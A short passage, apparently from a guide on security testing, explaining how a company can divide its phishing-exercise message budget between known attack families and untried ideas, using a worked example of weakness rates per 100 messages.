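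Until someone does this, a company can use its own results to divide the budget. Suppose the phishing exercise finds two weaknesses with the 350 messages for listed families and three with the 150 reserved for unlisted ideas. That is about 0.6 weaknesses per 100 messages for the listed families and 2 per 100 for the unlisted ideas. With so few weaknesses, the difference could easily be luck, but if it continues over several exercises, the list is probably out of date. The company should then add the new weaknesses to the list and reserve more messages for unlisted ideas in the next exercise.
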